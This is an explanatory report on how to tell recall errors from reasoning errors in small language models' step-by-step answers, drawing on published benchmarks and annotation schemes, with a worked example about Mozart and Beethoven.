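# Telling recall errors from reasoning errors in small language models' step-by-step answers

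## Two ways a step-by-step answer goes wrong

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the text so far and on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. The parameters also serve as a memory. Nobody enters facts into them one by one, but a trained model can answer many factual questions without a document or search engine, and those answers can only come from the parameters.

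Most current models can also write out intermediate steps, called a trace, before they give a final answer. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (Yee, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes this method, chain of thought, as breaking a complex task into sub-tasks and using the output of one as the input for the next. If the answer is wrong, a reader can look through the trace for the error, which isn't possible with only a "yes" or "no".

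The question of what went wrong comes up most often with small models, which have less room for facts. "Small" has no fixed meaning. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) defines a small model as one that runs on a common consumer device fast enough to serve one user, which as of 2025 covers most models below 10 billion parameters. A survey, *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), sets the range at 1 to 12 billion and includes a few models of about 20 billion. Here, "small" means up to about 10 billion parameters. The actual size always matters, because a 1-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter model can behave very differently.

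Two kinds of faulty step can lead to a wrong answer. A *recall error* is a step that misstates or omits a fact the model had to supply from its own memory. A *reasoning error* is a step whose conclusion does not follow from the available facts and earlier steps.

### One question, two wrong traces

Answering the question "Was the composer of *The Magic Flute* born before the composer of *Fidelio*?" takes four facts (two composers and two birth years) and one comparison. Mozart wrote the first opera and Beethoven the second. Mozart was born in 1756 and Beethoven in 1770, so the answer is yes. The two invented traces below both reach the wrong answer.

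| Step | First trace | Second trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mozart composed *The Magic Flute*. | Mozart composed *The Magic Flute*. |
| 2 | Beethoven composed *Fidelio*. | Beethoven composed *Fidelio*. |
| 3 | Mozart was born in 1776. | Mozart was born in 1756. |
| 4 | Beethoven was born in 1770. | Beethoven was born in 1770. |
| 5 | So Mozart was not born first. The answer is no. | So Mozart was not born first. The answer is no. |

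Both traces end with the same false statement in step 5. In the first trace, step 3 is a recall error and the *first false step*, the earliest step that commits to something false or invalid. Step 5 follows from the steps above it, since someone born in 1776 was not born before someone born in 1770. It is a *propagated error*, wrong only because it builds on step 3. In the second trace, every fact is right and step 5 is the first false step, a reasoning error.

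Models do produce traces like the second one. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026) gave several models chains of true/false operations and defined each operation in the prompt, so the models didn't have to recall anything. On chains of seven operations, Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from Anthropic, got 31 of 450 problems wrong. In all 31, the written steps were correct but the declared answer was wrong. When shown the same traces in a new conversation and asked what value the last step had computed, the model gave the right value every time. This shows that the pattern exists, but the result comes from a large model on one kind of puzzle, so it can't be used to estimate how often small models do the same.

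One sentence can also contain both a fact and an inference. "Mozart, born in 1756, was younger than Beethoven" gets the year right and the comparison wrong. An early scheme, in *Disentangling Memory and Reasoning Ability in Large Language Models* (2024), gave each step a single label, "memory" or "reason", so it could not label both parts of such a sentence. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025), a study of 7-billion-parameter models on medical and mathematical questions, uses a better method, which splits each step into the knowledge it uses and the inference it makes and judges the two separately.

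### Facts the model lacks and facts it cannot reach

Why would a model write 1776? Its parameters may not hold Mozart's birth year at all, which is a *storage failure*. Or they may hold it and the model still does not produce it when the trace needs it, which is an *access failure*. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, took their title from this distinction. Their example is the rock band Oasis, whose first gig was at the Boardwalk club. A model may correctly answer where Oasis first played and yet fail when the question is which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. The fact is in the parameters, but the second question does not bring it out. (Their term "recall failure" covers only this lost-key case, whereas a recall error as defined above can have either cause.)

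Calderon and colleagues count a fact as stored if the model can supply it when given the source passage up to just before the answer. They profiled 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in 13 models. In Gemma3, a family of open models from Google, the share of facts that were neither stored nor otherwise answerable fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Over the same range, access failures made up a growing share of all failures, peaking at 33% of facts even when the model could write out steps before answering. When one of the smallest models fails, a missing fact is therefore the more likely explanation, but it becomes less likely as model size increases.

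*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) provides other evidence for access failures. It supplies only the first token of the correct answer and lets the model finish. Across 16 models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers are longer than one token. Random, incorrect and generic openings did not help. A correct first token also narrows the possible answers, so some of the recovered answers may be guesses, but it seems unlikely that all of them are.

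The two-way split is a simplification. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) argues that a model has to squeeze many facts into a finite memory, so a fact can be present in the training data but stored too imprecisely to recall correctly. For example, a model might store that Mozart was born in the middle of the eighteenth century, but not the exact year. If no prompt brings out 1756, it is sensible to call this a storage failure, since the model doesn't hold the fact the question needs. The imprecise version might be enough for a comparison with Beethoven, but not for a question about Mozart's exact age.

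### Cases on the border

Plenty of real errors are harder to place than a wrong birth year. The most useful set of categories for them comes from Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-Ben*, a collection of 3,595 step-by-step solutions to science and logic problems. Fifteen language models wrote the solutions. Human annotators then marked the first wrong step in each faulty one and gave it one of five types:

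- A knowledge-based error uses outside knowledge that is false.
- A factual error contradicts information in the problem itself, as when the problem places John in New York and a step places him in London.
- A computational error is a miscalculation.
- A logical error is a conclusion that the available information does not support.
- "Others" takes what is left.

The names are a little confusing, because most people would call a false birth year a factual error, but here it is a knowledge-based one. The distinction is still useful, because a model that misquotes its prompt already had the right fact in the text and didn't need to recall it. Yee and colleagues found some evidence that such errors behave differently from others. They altered numbers in correct traces by GPT-4, a large OpenAI model, and had it continue from there. It recovered most often when the altered number had been copied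 from earlier in the text, where the correct number remained, and least often when the false number had already appeared twice.

The table shows how the two definitions apply to the awkward cases. LSR-Ben does not name all of them, so the third column gives the nearest type.

| Case | Example | Nearest LSR-Ben type | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting the prompt | The prompt gives 1770 for Beethoven and a step uses 1750 | Factual | Neither |
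| Misreading the question | The trace works out which opera is older | Factual or others | Neither |
| Arithmetic slip | "1756 − 1770 = 14, so Mozart was born later" | Computational | Reasoning error, with its own count |
| Irrelevant fact | "*The Magic Flute* opened in 1791 and *Fidelio* in 1805, so Mozart was born first" | Logical | Reasoning error |
| Needed fact left out | The trace answers without ever giving Beethoven's birth year | Logical | Recall error |
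| Misremembered formula | "The area of a circle is 2πr" | Knowledge-based | Recall error |
| Right formula, wrong case | πr² applied to an ellipse | Logical | Reasoning error |

Some of these classifications are debatable, including that of arithmetic errors. A wrong sum counts as a reasoning error because it does not follow from its numbers, but a model may well have memorised small sums much as it memorised birth years. The choice can change the result. In LSR-Ben's chemistry problems, 46.5% of the errors are computational, 28.6% logical and 13.0% knowledge-based, so reasoning errors make up about three quarters of the total if arithmetic is included and less than a third if it is not. Reporting arithmetic errors separately lets readers decide how to classify them.

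An irrelevant fact in a trace is an error only if a conclusion depends on it. This happens in the table's example of the two premieres, even though the dates and the answer are correct.

An omitted fact is the hardest error to classify, because a conclusion drawn from too few premises looks like bad reasoning. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles, classifies "insufficient premise" as a logic error and reserves "information omission" for a premise that the model overlooked in the text. But its puzzles supply every fact, so any premise from outside the puzzle counts as an error, and an omission cannot be a failure of memory. In the opera question, the model has to supply Beethoven's year itself, so a missing year counts as a recall error, at least until a separate question shows whether the model can supply it.

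A model's written steps may not show whether an error came from recall or reasoning. In a medical case from *Knowledge or Reasoning?*, a 7-billion-parameter model got every medical fact in its steps right but still chose the wrong drug, fluorometholone, without considering ketotifen, which has fewer side effects. The model may have lacked that fact about ketotifen, or it may have had the fact and failed to use it.

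Stating a rule or formula incorrectly is a recall error, and applying a correct one where it does not hold is a reasoning error. If a trace applies a rule without stating it, an error could be of either kind. Several studies do not make this distinction. *ReasoningLens* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses "knowledge error" for both incorrect recall and misuse of knowledge, and groups arithmetic mistakes with faulty syntax under "formal error". *MMErroR* (2026), a benchmark for models that also read images, uses "knowledge deployment error" for misused or misapplied laws and formulas, though it has a separate category for misunderstood questions.

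Anyone comparing published error shares should therefore read the definitions first. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) uses "factual errors" for nearly every kind of mistake in an 8-billion-parameter model's traces, including wrong arithmetic, misapplied formulas, false recall and invalid logic.

*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) sorts the errors of a 7-billion-parameter model into factual, mathematical, logical and executional (a bug in the code that computes the answer). In its examples, getting the sign wrong in a standard matrix identity is a factual error, expanding (2x − 1)² as x² − 2x + 1 is a mathematical error, and deriving that a quantity grows as z² but then concluding that it scales as z⁻² is a logical error. But the factual category also includes misreading the problem and contradicting one's own earlier results.

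After reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct answers, factual errors on the 20 most improved problems fell from 0.59 to 0.37 per wrong attempt. The paper concludes that the training mainly grounded the model in correct domain knowledge. That may be true, but fewer misreadings would produce the same drop, because the factual-error label doesn't distinguish misreadings from gaps in knowledge.

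### What final-answer accuracy hides

A test that scores only the final answer gives the two opera traces the same score, but they need different fixes. Supplying Mozart's birth year would fix the first trace but not the second, which already had it. Calderon and colleagues point out that accuracy also can't distinguish the two kinds of recall error, although a missing fact calls for a larger model or more training data, while a stored but unreachable fact calls for better use of what the model already stores.

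Accuracy also misses errors that don't change the final answer. If a trace gives Mozart's birth year as 1757, it contains a recall error, but the answer is still yes. An error is *load-bearing* if correcting it would change the final answer. The 1776 in the first trace is load-bearing, but the 1757 is not. For the same model, the number of false statements can be quite different from the number of load-bearing ones.

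A test's name also doesn't show whether a low score reflects poor recall or poor reasoning. In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected science questions chosen to require reasoning, but found that some still took little deduction once the relevant fact was recalled. The mix of errors also varies by subject. In LSR-Ben, knowledge-based errors make up 43.5% of the errors in biology and none of those in deductive logic, where the source problems are designed to require no outside knowledge.

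## Choosing questions that can tell the two errors apart

The opera question has three of the features a diagnosis needs. An investigator can list its four facts in advance, there is one obvious way to join them, and there is only one correct answer. Its weakness is that it is a yes-or-no question, so a guess would be right half the time. A trace could give the wrong birth years for both composers, such as 1776 for Mozart and 1790 for Beethoven, and still reach the correct answer, yes.

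A reader who has no list of the required facts may not notice when a trace leaves one out. It is also hard to tell whether a conclusion follows from those facts without a known way of combining them. If a question has two defensible answers, a grader may mark a sound trace wrong, and many faulty traces will pass as correct when the answer is easy to guess.

### Questions that come with a list of facts

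One way to get such questions is to build them out of simpler ones. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, made about 25,000 "multi-hop" questions by chaining two to four single-fact questions from existing Wikipedia-based collections. Each comes with its gold decomposition, the reference list of sub-questions and answers. In one example, the task is to say when Napoleon occupied a city, which the question identifies only through a woman who died there and her daughter's taste in furnishings:

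| Step | Sub-question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who brought Louis XVI style to the court? | Marie Antoinette |
| 2 | Who was the mother of #1? | Maria Theresa |
| 3 | In what city did #2 die? | Vienna |
| 4 | When did Napoleon occupy #3? | 1805 |

The placeholders (#1 and so on) described in *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) help diagnose errors. If a model gets step 2 wrong, an investigator can put the correct answer, "Maria Theresa", into step 3 and see whether the model gets the rest right.

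A chain like this is useful only if the model has to work through every step. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and can answer the last step without the earlier ones with probability *r*. It completes all *k* steps correctly with probability at most *p^k*, while the shortcut succeeds with probability *r* however long the chain is. For a weak model with *p* = 0.5, a four-step chain succeeds at most about 6% of the time, so a shortcut that works 10% of the time succeeds more often. Trivedi and colleagues therefore masked the earlier answer in each later question and dropped the question if a trained model could still answer it. Only 26.5% of the later questions remained.

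MuSiQue has a drawback for testing recall because it was designed as a reading test, with 20 paragraphs per question. Its designers removed opening questions that trained models could answer without the paragraph, so the remaining facts lean towards the obscure. If an investigator removes the paragraphs to test memory, recall errors will probably look more common than they are in ordinary use. Newer models can answer some of these questions without the paragraphs. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) note in *SynthWorlds* that Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model from Meta, scores over 26% on MuSiQue with no documents, measured by word overlap with the reference answers.

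The closest match to the opera question is in 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of 192,606 questions generated from Wikipedia and its companion database, Wikidata. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes how the set was made. One of its templates produces "Which movie has the director born first, La La Land or Tenet?" The dataset includes the facts as triples, such as (La La Land, distributor, Summit Entertainment), and sometimes the rule for joining them, such as that a father's father is a grandfather.

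But about half of the questions are comparisons, most of which have only two possible answers. Ho and colleagues balanced the yes and no answers, so a model can't score well by always answering no, but it can still get about half of them right by guessing. The 86,979 compositional questions, such as who founded the company that distributed *La La Land*, are a better choice because the answer is a name. They take some preparation because the set has no written sub-questions. Liu, Fu and Wu (2026) had to construct the steps from the triples for *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*.

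Their experiments also show that gold decompositions can help distinguish a failure to break up the question from a failure to draw the inferences. When they gave Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter open model from Alibaba, the correct MuSiQue sub-questions and the paragraphs, it linked the steps almost perfectly (0.97 out of 1). When it had to break up the question itself, it recovered only 53% of the correct links. So a model may be able to follow a plan that it can't produce.

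Some questions require far more than four facts. *KnowledgeBerg* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,800 multiple-choice questions that each depend on a complete list, such as the 88 constellations, and on a known series of operations such as filtering, counting and comparing. The median list has 12 items. Each question has eight to ten options, so random guessing gives only 10% to 12.5% accuracy.

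They tested 11 open models of 0.8 to 70 billion parameters. How completely a model could list the facts had almost no relation to whether it answered the question correctly (a rank correlation of 0.002). The effect of supplying the list depended on how the model had to answer:

| Prompt | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question only | 31.9% |
| Question and full list of facts | 33.9% |
| Question and request for step-by-step reasoning | 34.1% |
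| Question, full list and step-by-step reasoning | 46.8% |

Supplying the missing facts gained 12.7 points with step-by-step reasoning but only 2 points without it. An investigator who compared only the first two rows, which lack step-by-step reasoning, would conclude that missing facts hardly matter. It therefore doesn't make much sense to ask what percentage of a model's failures on these questions is due to knowledge without saying how the model was allowed to reason.

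### Questions with every rule in the prompt

The opposite approach is to make recall unnecessary. *KOR-Bench* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2024) puts a newly invented or altered rule in the prompt, along with a problem that applies it. It has 25 rules in each of five categories (operations, logic, ciphers, puzzles and fictional worlds) and ten problems per rule. Qwen2.5-7B got 55.6% of the operation problems right but only 6.4% of the ciphers and 6.0% of the puzzles. Those scores are two years old and are a poor guide to current small models, but the spread suggests that a single "reasoning score" can depend heavily on which kinds of problem it includes.

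A wrong answer on KOR-Bench is not always a reasoning error. The operation problems still require the model to remember ordinary mathematics. The prompts can also be long, and the rules for a fictional world average more than 4,500 characters. A model may therefore misread them, which is neither a recall error nor a reasoning error.

Gu and colleagues point out another ambiguity. If a model fails on invented material, the chain may be too hard, or the model may be missing background knowledge that it normally leans on. Their solution is to write every question twice, once with real names and once with invented ones. Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale, so the structure stays the same. The difference in scores,

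KA = P(real) − P(invented),

is the "knowledge advantage", the part of the performance that comes from stored facts. This is a figure for a whole set of questions, but a pair can also give a clue about a single failure. If a model solves the invented version from documents, it can evidently make the inference, so a failure on the real version from memory points towards recall.

Researchers can also start from a failure and write new questions around it. In *STRESSEVAL*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, a large OpenAI model, diagnose wrong answers and then write two kinds of follow-up question. If the diagnosis is a missing fact, the new question still depends on that fact. If it is faulty reasoning, the new question repeats the same trap with invented entities and supplies all the information needed to answer. Chen and colleagues keep the two kinds separate because a generated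 question can easily mix both causes of error. The method's weak point is the diagnosis, since a mistake there would lead to follow-ups that test the wrong thing.

### Exam questions that mix both demands

Most people who deploy a model care about real subjects more than invented ciphers, and real exams need both facts and inference. Li and colleagues tried to extract the questions that mainly test reasoning from a suite of 15,567 science questions. Their filter uses o3-mini and o4-mini, two commercial OpenAI models with a "reasoning effort" setting that limits how much they write before answering:

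1. Run both models on every question at low effort and at high effort. (High effort costs roughly six to eight times as much per question.)
2. For each model, keep the questions it gets wrong at low effort and right at high effort.
3. Combine the two sets.

The resulting subset, SCIREAS-PRO, has 1,260 questions, or 8% of the suite. As a check, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 the failed low-effort answer and the successful high-effort one and used it to classify why the first had failed. GPT-4.1 attributed the failure to insufficient reasoning rather than missing knowledge in 91% of cases. The researchers also classified 80 samples by hand and got 90%.

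The filter rests on the doubtful assumption that a model can access the same facts at both settings and only its reasoning differs. Li and colleagues themselves conclude from KRUX, a separate test that supplies models with facts, that longer reasoning helps models recall facts they already store. A question could therefore enter SCIREAS-PRO because longer reasoning helped the model recall a fact it had otherwise failed to retrieve. The manual check makes it unlikely that most of the questions entered this way, but it covers only 80 cases, and the raters were judging their own filter.

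A question can also qualify by chance, because the models' outputs vary from run to run. If a model gets a question right half the time at both low and high effort, and each setting gets a single run, the model has a one in four chance of being wrong at low effort and right at high effort. With two such models, the question has a 44% chance of qualifying through at least one of them.

The filter shows at best that o3-mini or o4-mini had the necessary facts. A 7-billion-parameter model may not have them, so its failure on the same question could easily be a recall error. Qwen2.5-7B scores 14% on SCIREAS-PRO, but that score alone doesn't show how many of its failures are recall errors. Of the set's 1,260 questions, 1,172 contain quantities, which is another reason to count arithmetic slips separately.

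Other researchers label the questions directly. Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on exam questions that experts had marked as needing mainly knowledge or mainly reasoning. On 100 held-out questions, half of each kind, the classifier matched the existing labels 81% of the time, and a medical expert matched them 79% of the time. A rule based only on the question's word count reached 72%, so the classifier may be relying largely on length. Across 11 medical benchmarks, it labelled 32.8% of questions as reasoning-heavy. *MediQAl* (2025) uses GPT-4o to sort French medical exam questions into "Understanding" and "Reasoning".

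Labelling questions "reasoning-heavy" or "knowledge-heavy" is useful for describing an exam, but it doesn't identify which error a model made in a given answer. In one reasoning-heavy example from Thapa and colleagues, a mechanic repairing a tractor becomes short of breath, with contracted pupils and wheezing, and the task is to choose the treatment. A model might correctly infer pesticide poisoning and then misremember the antidote, which is a recall error on a reasoning question. A model could also make a reasoning error on a knowledge-heavy question. One such question is why genetic drift matters less in human evolution now than twenty thousand years ago, and a model could know that populations have grown and still draw the wrong conclusion.

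The scores are another reason to be cautious about the labels. Asking Llama-3.1-8B to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 48.4% to 56.9% on knowledge-heavy questions, but only from 36.0% to 40.7% on reasoning-heavy ones. If the labels separated knowledge from reasoning cleanly, accuracy should probably have risen more on the reasoning-heavy questions.

### Guessing and faulty answer keys

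Most of these exams are multiple choice, which makes grading easy and diagnosis harder. If a model can really solve a share *k* of the questions and guesses evenly among *m* options on the rest, its accuracy is

*a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*.

If a model guesses evenly among four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, 50% accuracy means that it knows the answer to a third of the questions (*k* = 1/3) and that a third of its correct answers are lucky guesses. With ten options, only a ninth are. The true share may be higher, because real models can often rule out an option or two before guessing. An investigator should therefore read traces with correct answers as well as wrong ones. The options can also help a model recall a fact, so a recall error that would appear in an open question may not appear in a multiple-choice one.

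Removing the options makes answers harder to grade. A common measure, F1, scores the overlap between the words in an answer and those in the reference. "President Barack Obama" scores only 0.8 against the reference "Barack Obama", although it is right. For one of Ho and colleagues' questions, the reference is "John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter", and the reply "John Cecil, 6th Earl of Exeter" scores higher, at 0.83, although it names the wrong man. Language models can also grade answers, but *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) warns that researchers often use both methods without checking them against human judgement. For a diagnosis on a few hundred questions, it's worth having a person check the grades.

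The reference answers may be wrong. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), about 6.7% of the answers in MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, are faulty, with the errors concentrated in virology, professional medicine and college mathematics. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes how later benchmarks copy such errors from earlier ones. The paper's automatic check can narrow the search for them, since 81% of the questions it flagged were mislabelled or subjective, against 3% of the rest. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) traces wrong reference answers in a benchmark of clinical calculations to recurring causes, including values misread from the patient's notes. It suggests "not available" as the correct answer when a question is impossible.

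Faulty answer keys do more damage to a study of errors than to an accuracy score. When the key is wrong and the trace is right, someone looking for a false step may well label one that isn't there. The problem also grows with the model's ability. If 6.7% of the keys are wrong, correct answers make up about 4% of the apparent errors for a model that is truly right 40% of the time, and more than a third for a model that is right 90% of the time. This alone can distort a comparison between small and large models, so the keys need checking before anyone labels the traces.

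### Asking each question several times

Even on a well-made question, a single wrong answer may be due to chance. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. A model that gets Mozart's birth year right nine times out of ten has a different problem from one that gets it wrong every time. Running the model at temperature zero doesn't solve this, because it generally produces the same answer each time, whether or not that answer is typical of the model.

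The remedy is to sample each question repeatedly at a normal temperature and record the share of correct answers. A handful of samples isn't enough, because a model that answers a question correctly 30% of the time will fail five times in a row about 17% of the time, but 16 times in a row only 0.3% of the time. Sixteen failures out of 16 are still consistent with a success rate of up to about 17%, so "standing failure" should mean that the model is rarely or never right, not that it is incapable of answering correctly.

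Majority voting gives a rough estimate of how much chance slips matter across a whole benchmark. On KnowledgeBerg, taking the most common of 16 answers improved all 11 models, by 2.7 to 4.4 points, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that a substantial portion of the errors comes from instability. That seems too strong, since the average gain corrects only about 5% of the errors. The true share of unstable answers is probably higher, though, because voting can't help when the right answer appears in some samples but isn't the most common. In Thapa and colleagues' medical tests, voting over 64 answers from Llama-3.1-8B, without step-by-step reasoning, gained 2.2 points on knowledge-heavy questions and 0.5 on reasoning-heavy ones. Voting left most of the failures in both studies uncorrected, and the traces of those failures most need reading.

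## Finding the first false step and labelling it

The next job is to read the traces of the questions a model keeps getting wrong. This is easier in a fixed order, with one judgement at a time:

1. Split the trace into single claims, so that no claim contains both a fact and an inference.
2. Mark each claim as a recalled fact, a fact from the prompt or an inference.
3. Check recalled facts against a reliable source and prompt facts against the prompt. Check an inference only against the premises the trace gives for it, even if those premises are false.
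4. Use these checks to find the first false step.
5. Mark any propagated errors among the later claims.
6. Test whether the error is load-bearing by correcting it on paper and working through the rest of the trace again.

The table applies the first five steps to the two opera traces. Step 5 of each trace contains two claims, so it takes up two rows.

| Claim | Type | Check against | First trace | Second trace |
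|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mozart composed *The Magic Flute* | Recalled fact | Source | True | True |
| 2. Beethoven composed *Fidelio* | Recalled fact | Source | True | True |
| 3. Mozart's birth year | Recalled fact | Source | False (1776): first false step, recall error | True (1756) |
| 4. Beethoven's birth year | Recalled fact | Source | True | True |
| 5a. Mozart was not born first | Inference | Claims 3 and 4 as written | Follows: propagated error | Does not follow: first false step, reasoning error |
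| 5b. The answer is no | Inference | Claim 5a | Follows: propagated error | Follows: propagated error |

Both errors are load-bearing, since correcting either one turns its trace's answer into yes.

The third step of the procedure matters most, because a reader who checked only whether each claim was true would reject 5a in both traces and find a reasoning error in a trace that has none.

An omitted fact leaves no claim to check, so the reader also has to compare the trace with the question's list of required facts.

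### Splitting and sorting the claims

In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) give detailed rules for the first two steps. They treat each sentence as one unit unless its clauses do different jobs. They split a sentence such as "Since the speed of light is such-and-such, the particle's energy is so much" into a fact and an inference. They don't split a sentence whose premise comes after its conclusion, but a diagnosis of recall and reasoning errors should split these too. For example, "Mozart was born later, since his birth year was 1776" contains a recalled fact and an inference, and only the fact is wrong.

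Under their rules, a claim counts as a recalled fact only if it doesn't appear in the prompt or an earlier step and doesn't use information from either. A trace that gives Mozart's birth year as 1776 three times therefore contains one recall error and two restatements. Plans ("Let me compare the dates") and reflections ("That seems right") get their own labels, and a reader looking for errors can skip them. Assumptions also need a separate label, because a trace may include a false assumption in order to refute it.

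People can apply these labels consistently. Two annotators independently labelled each of 31 mathematics and science traces, and their agreement was 0.89 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Both worked from sentences that had already been split in the same way, so the figure does not measure whether they would have agreed on how to split them. Still, it suggests that sorting claims is fairly easy compared with deciding which are wrong.

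### How the labels developed

*Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (Liévin, Hother and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to separate the two errors. The team examined 50 traces by InstructGPT, a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model, on questions from the US medical licensing exam. A medical expert on the team checked each trace for at least one correct and at least one incorrect example of reasoning, recall and reading comprehension. Of the 34 traces with wrong answers, 29 had a reasoning error, 25 had incorrect or insufficient knowledge, and 17 had a misreading.

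That is 71 labels for 34 traces, and at least 20 of the traces must have had both a reasoning error and a knowledge error. The labels apply to whole traces, so they don't record which error came first or whether one led to the other. The counts of 29 and 25 are therefore weak evidence about whether reasoning or recall was the main problem.

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) recorded the position of the error instead. Its dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, has 2,186 traces by Google's PaLM 2 on five kinds of puzzle. For four of these, at least three people read each trace from the top and stopped at the first wrong step, so they didn't have to decide how to label a valid deduction from an earlier mistake. A program labelled most of the traces for the fifth, a bracket-matching task.

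The readers agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha of at least 0.98 on each of the four tasks. The best language model of the time, GPT-4, gave the right location in only 52.9% of cases. But puzzles such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking shuffled objects need no outside facts, so this collection can't show how well people tell recall errors from reasoning errors.

Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, labelled facts and inferences separately. Their dataset, REVEAL, contains 1,002 answers to 704 questions, with 3,360 steps in all. The questions come from four collections, including MuSiQue, and the answers from three models, the smallest with 20 billion parameters. Annotators gave each step up to four labels:

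- whether it is relevant to the question;
- whether it states a fact, draws an inference or does both;
- for a fact, whether Wikipedia paragraphs fully support it, partly support it, contradict it or do neither;
- for an inference, whether it follows from the question and the earlier steps.

Jacovi and colleagues split the work into two tasks because checking a fact and checking an inference can interfere with each other. Annotators who judged the inferences had to assume that every stated fact was true. In one example, the stated populations are 39.53 million for Texas and 39.24 million for California, and the conclusion is that Texas has more people. The inference counts as correct even though the figure for Texas is wrong.

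In REVEAL, 77.3% of the answers contain at least one step that the paragraphs don't fully support, and 18.5% contain a logical error. Many steps count as unsupported only because the search for evidence failed, so these figures don't show that recall errors are about four times as common as reasoning errors. When Jacovi and colleagues checked 40 unsupported steps by hand, 21 were true. A quarter of the questions ask for estimates, such as how much water a school uses in a week, which Wikipedia can seldom confirm. It is safer to label such claims "unverified" and look further before calling them recall errors.

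Published schemes also differ in how they treat a valid inference from a false premise, such as claim 5a in the first opera trace. *AudioProcessBench* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a set of traces about sound recordings, has the strictest scheme of the four in the table.

| Scheme | Label for a valid step built on an earlier error |
|---|---|
| Tyen and colleagues | None, because labelling stops at the first error |
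| Jacovi and colleagues | Correct, if the earlier error is a false fact |
| Lee and colleagues | Propagated error |
| Zhao and colleagues | Error, if the step takes the earlier mistake as a fact |

A trace with one false birth year and three valid steps built on it can be counted as having one error or four, depending on whether the labelling scheme includes propagated errors. For diagnosis, it is best to count the original error once and report propagated errors separately. Otherwise, a single recall error early in a long trace can look like a series of reasoning failures.

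### When the first false step is not the cause

This report's definition of the first false step follows *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, in which Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) labelled 237 traces on very hard physics questions. They recorded the earliest false step rather than the step most responsible for the answer, because judging responsibility requires a second, less reliable decision. The drawback is that the first false step may have nothing to do with the wrong answer.

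Suppose the second opera trace had given Mozart's birth year as 1757 and then, as before, concluded that Mozart was not born first. The first false step would be the birth year, a recall error. But correcting it to 1756 would not fix the answer, because the comparison is wrong with either date. A study that recorded only the first false step would count this failure as a recall error, although a reasoning error caused it.

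A trace with a correct answer can also contain a false step. In an example from Tyen and colleagues, the task is to sort four words alphabetically. The fourth step leaves out "hypochlorite", but the final list has all four words in the right order.

Lee and colleagues measured how often faulty steps connect to a final answer. They linked each step to its premises, used a judge model (a language model that labels another model's steps) to mark the faulty ones, and followed the links towards the final answer. They tested three reasoning models, which are trained to write long traces with checks and fresh starts, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. On average, 79.6% of the faulty steps did not connect to a final answer, 6.0% fed into a correct one and 14.4% fed into a wrong one. The share that did not connect was highest, at 89.3%, for DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter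 model, on the mathematics problems.

When the researchers checked 30 of the unused errors by hand, they found that the model had usually dropped the approach, corrected itself or rejected an assumption. Their error labels are less reliable. Of 153 steps that the judge model had marked as faulty, they found 61% clearly wrong, 19% somewhat wrong and 20% not wrong.

In Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model without this training, only 34% of the faulty steps in mathematics and 39% in science went unused. In DeepSeek-V3, another ordinary model, the share ranged from 90% in mathematics to 29% in science. Lee and colleagues tested no model smaller than 32 billion parameters, so their results don't show that most errors in a small model's trace are harmless. A small model that answers in five lines has little room to abandon an approach, so its errors probably matter more often, but one trained to write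 long traces could behave more like DeepSeek-R1.

The share of unused errors varies so much that a reader has to test each case. The simplest test is to correct one error and see whether the answer changes, but this can fail when a trace has several errors. Suppose the question is whether Mozart was born before Beethoven, and a trace has Mozart born in 1776, Beethoven born in 1750, and the answer no. The answer is still no if we correct only Mozart's year to 1756 or only Beethoven's to 1770. Neither error appears to affect the answer when tested alone, but correcting both changes it to yes.

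It is therefore safer to correct the errors in order from the top, keeping each correction in place, until the answer comes out right. The labeller can then undo any correction that turns out to be unnecessary. If the remaining corrections fix both recall and reasoning errors, the trace belongs in a "mixed" category. This test shows which errors the written argument depends on, although the model may have reached its answer in some other way.

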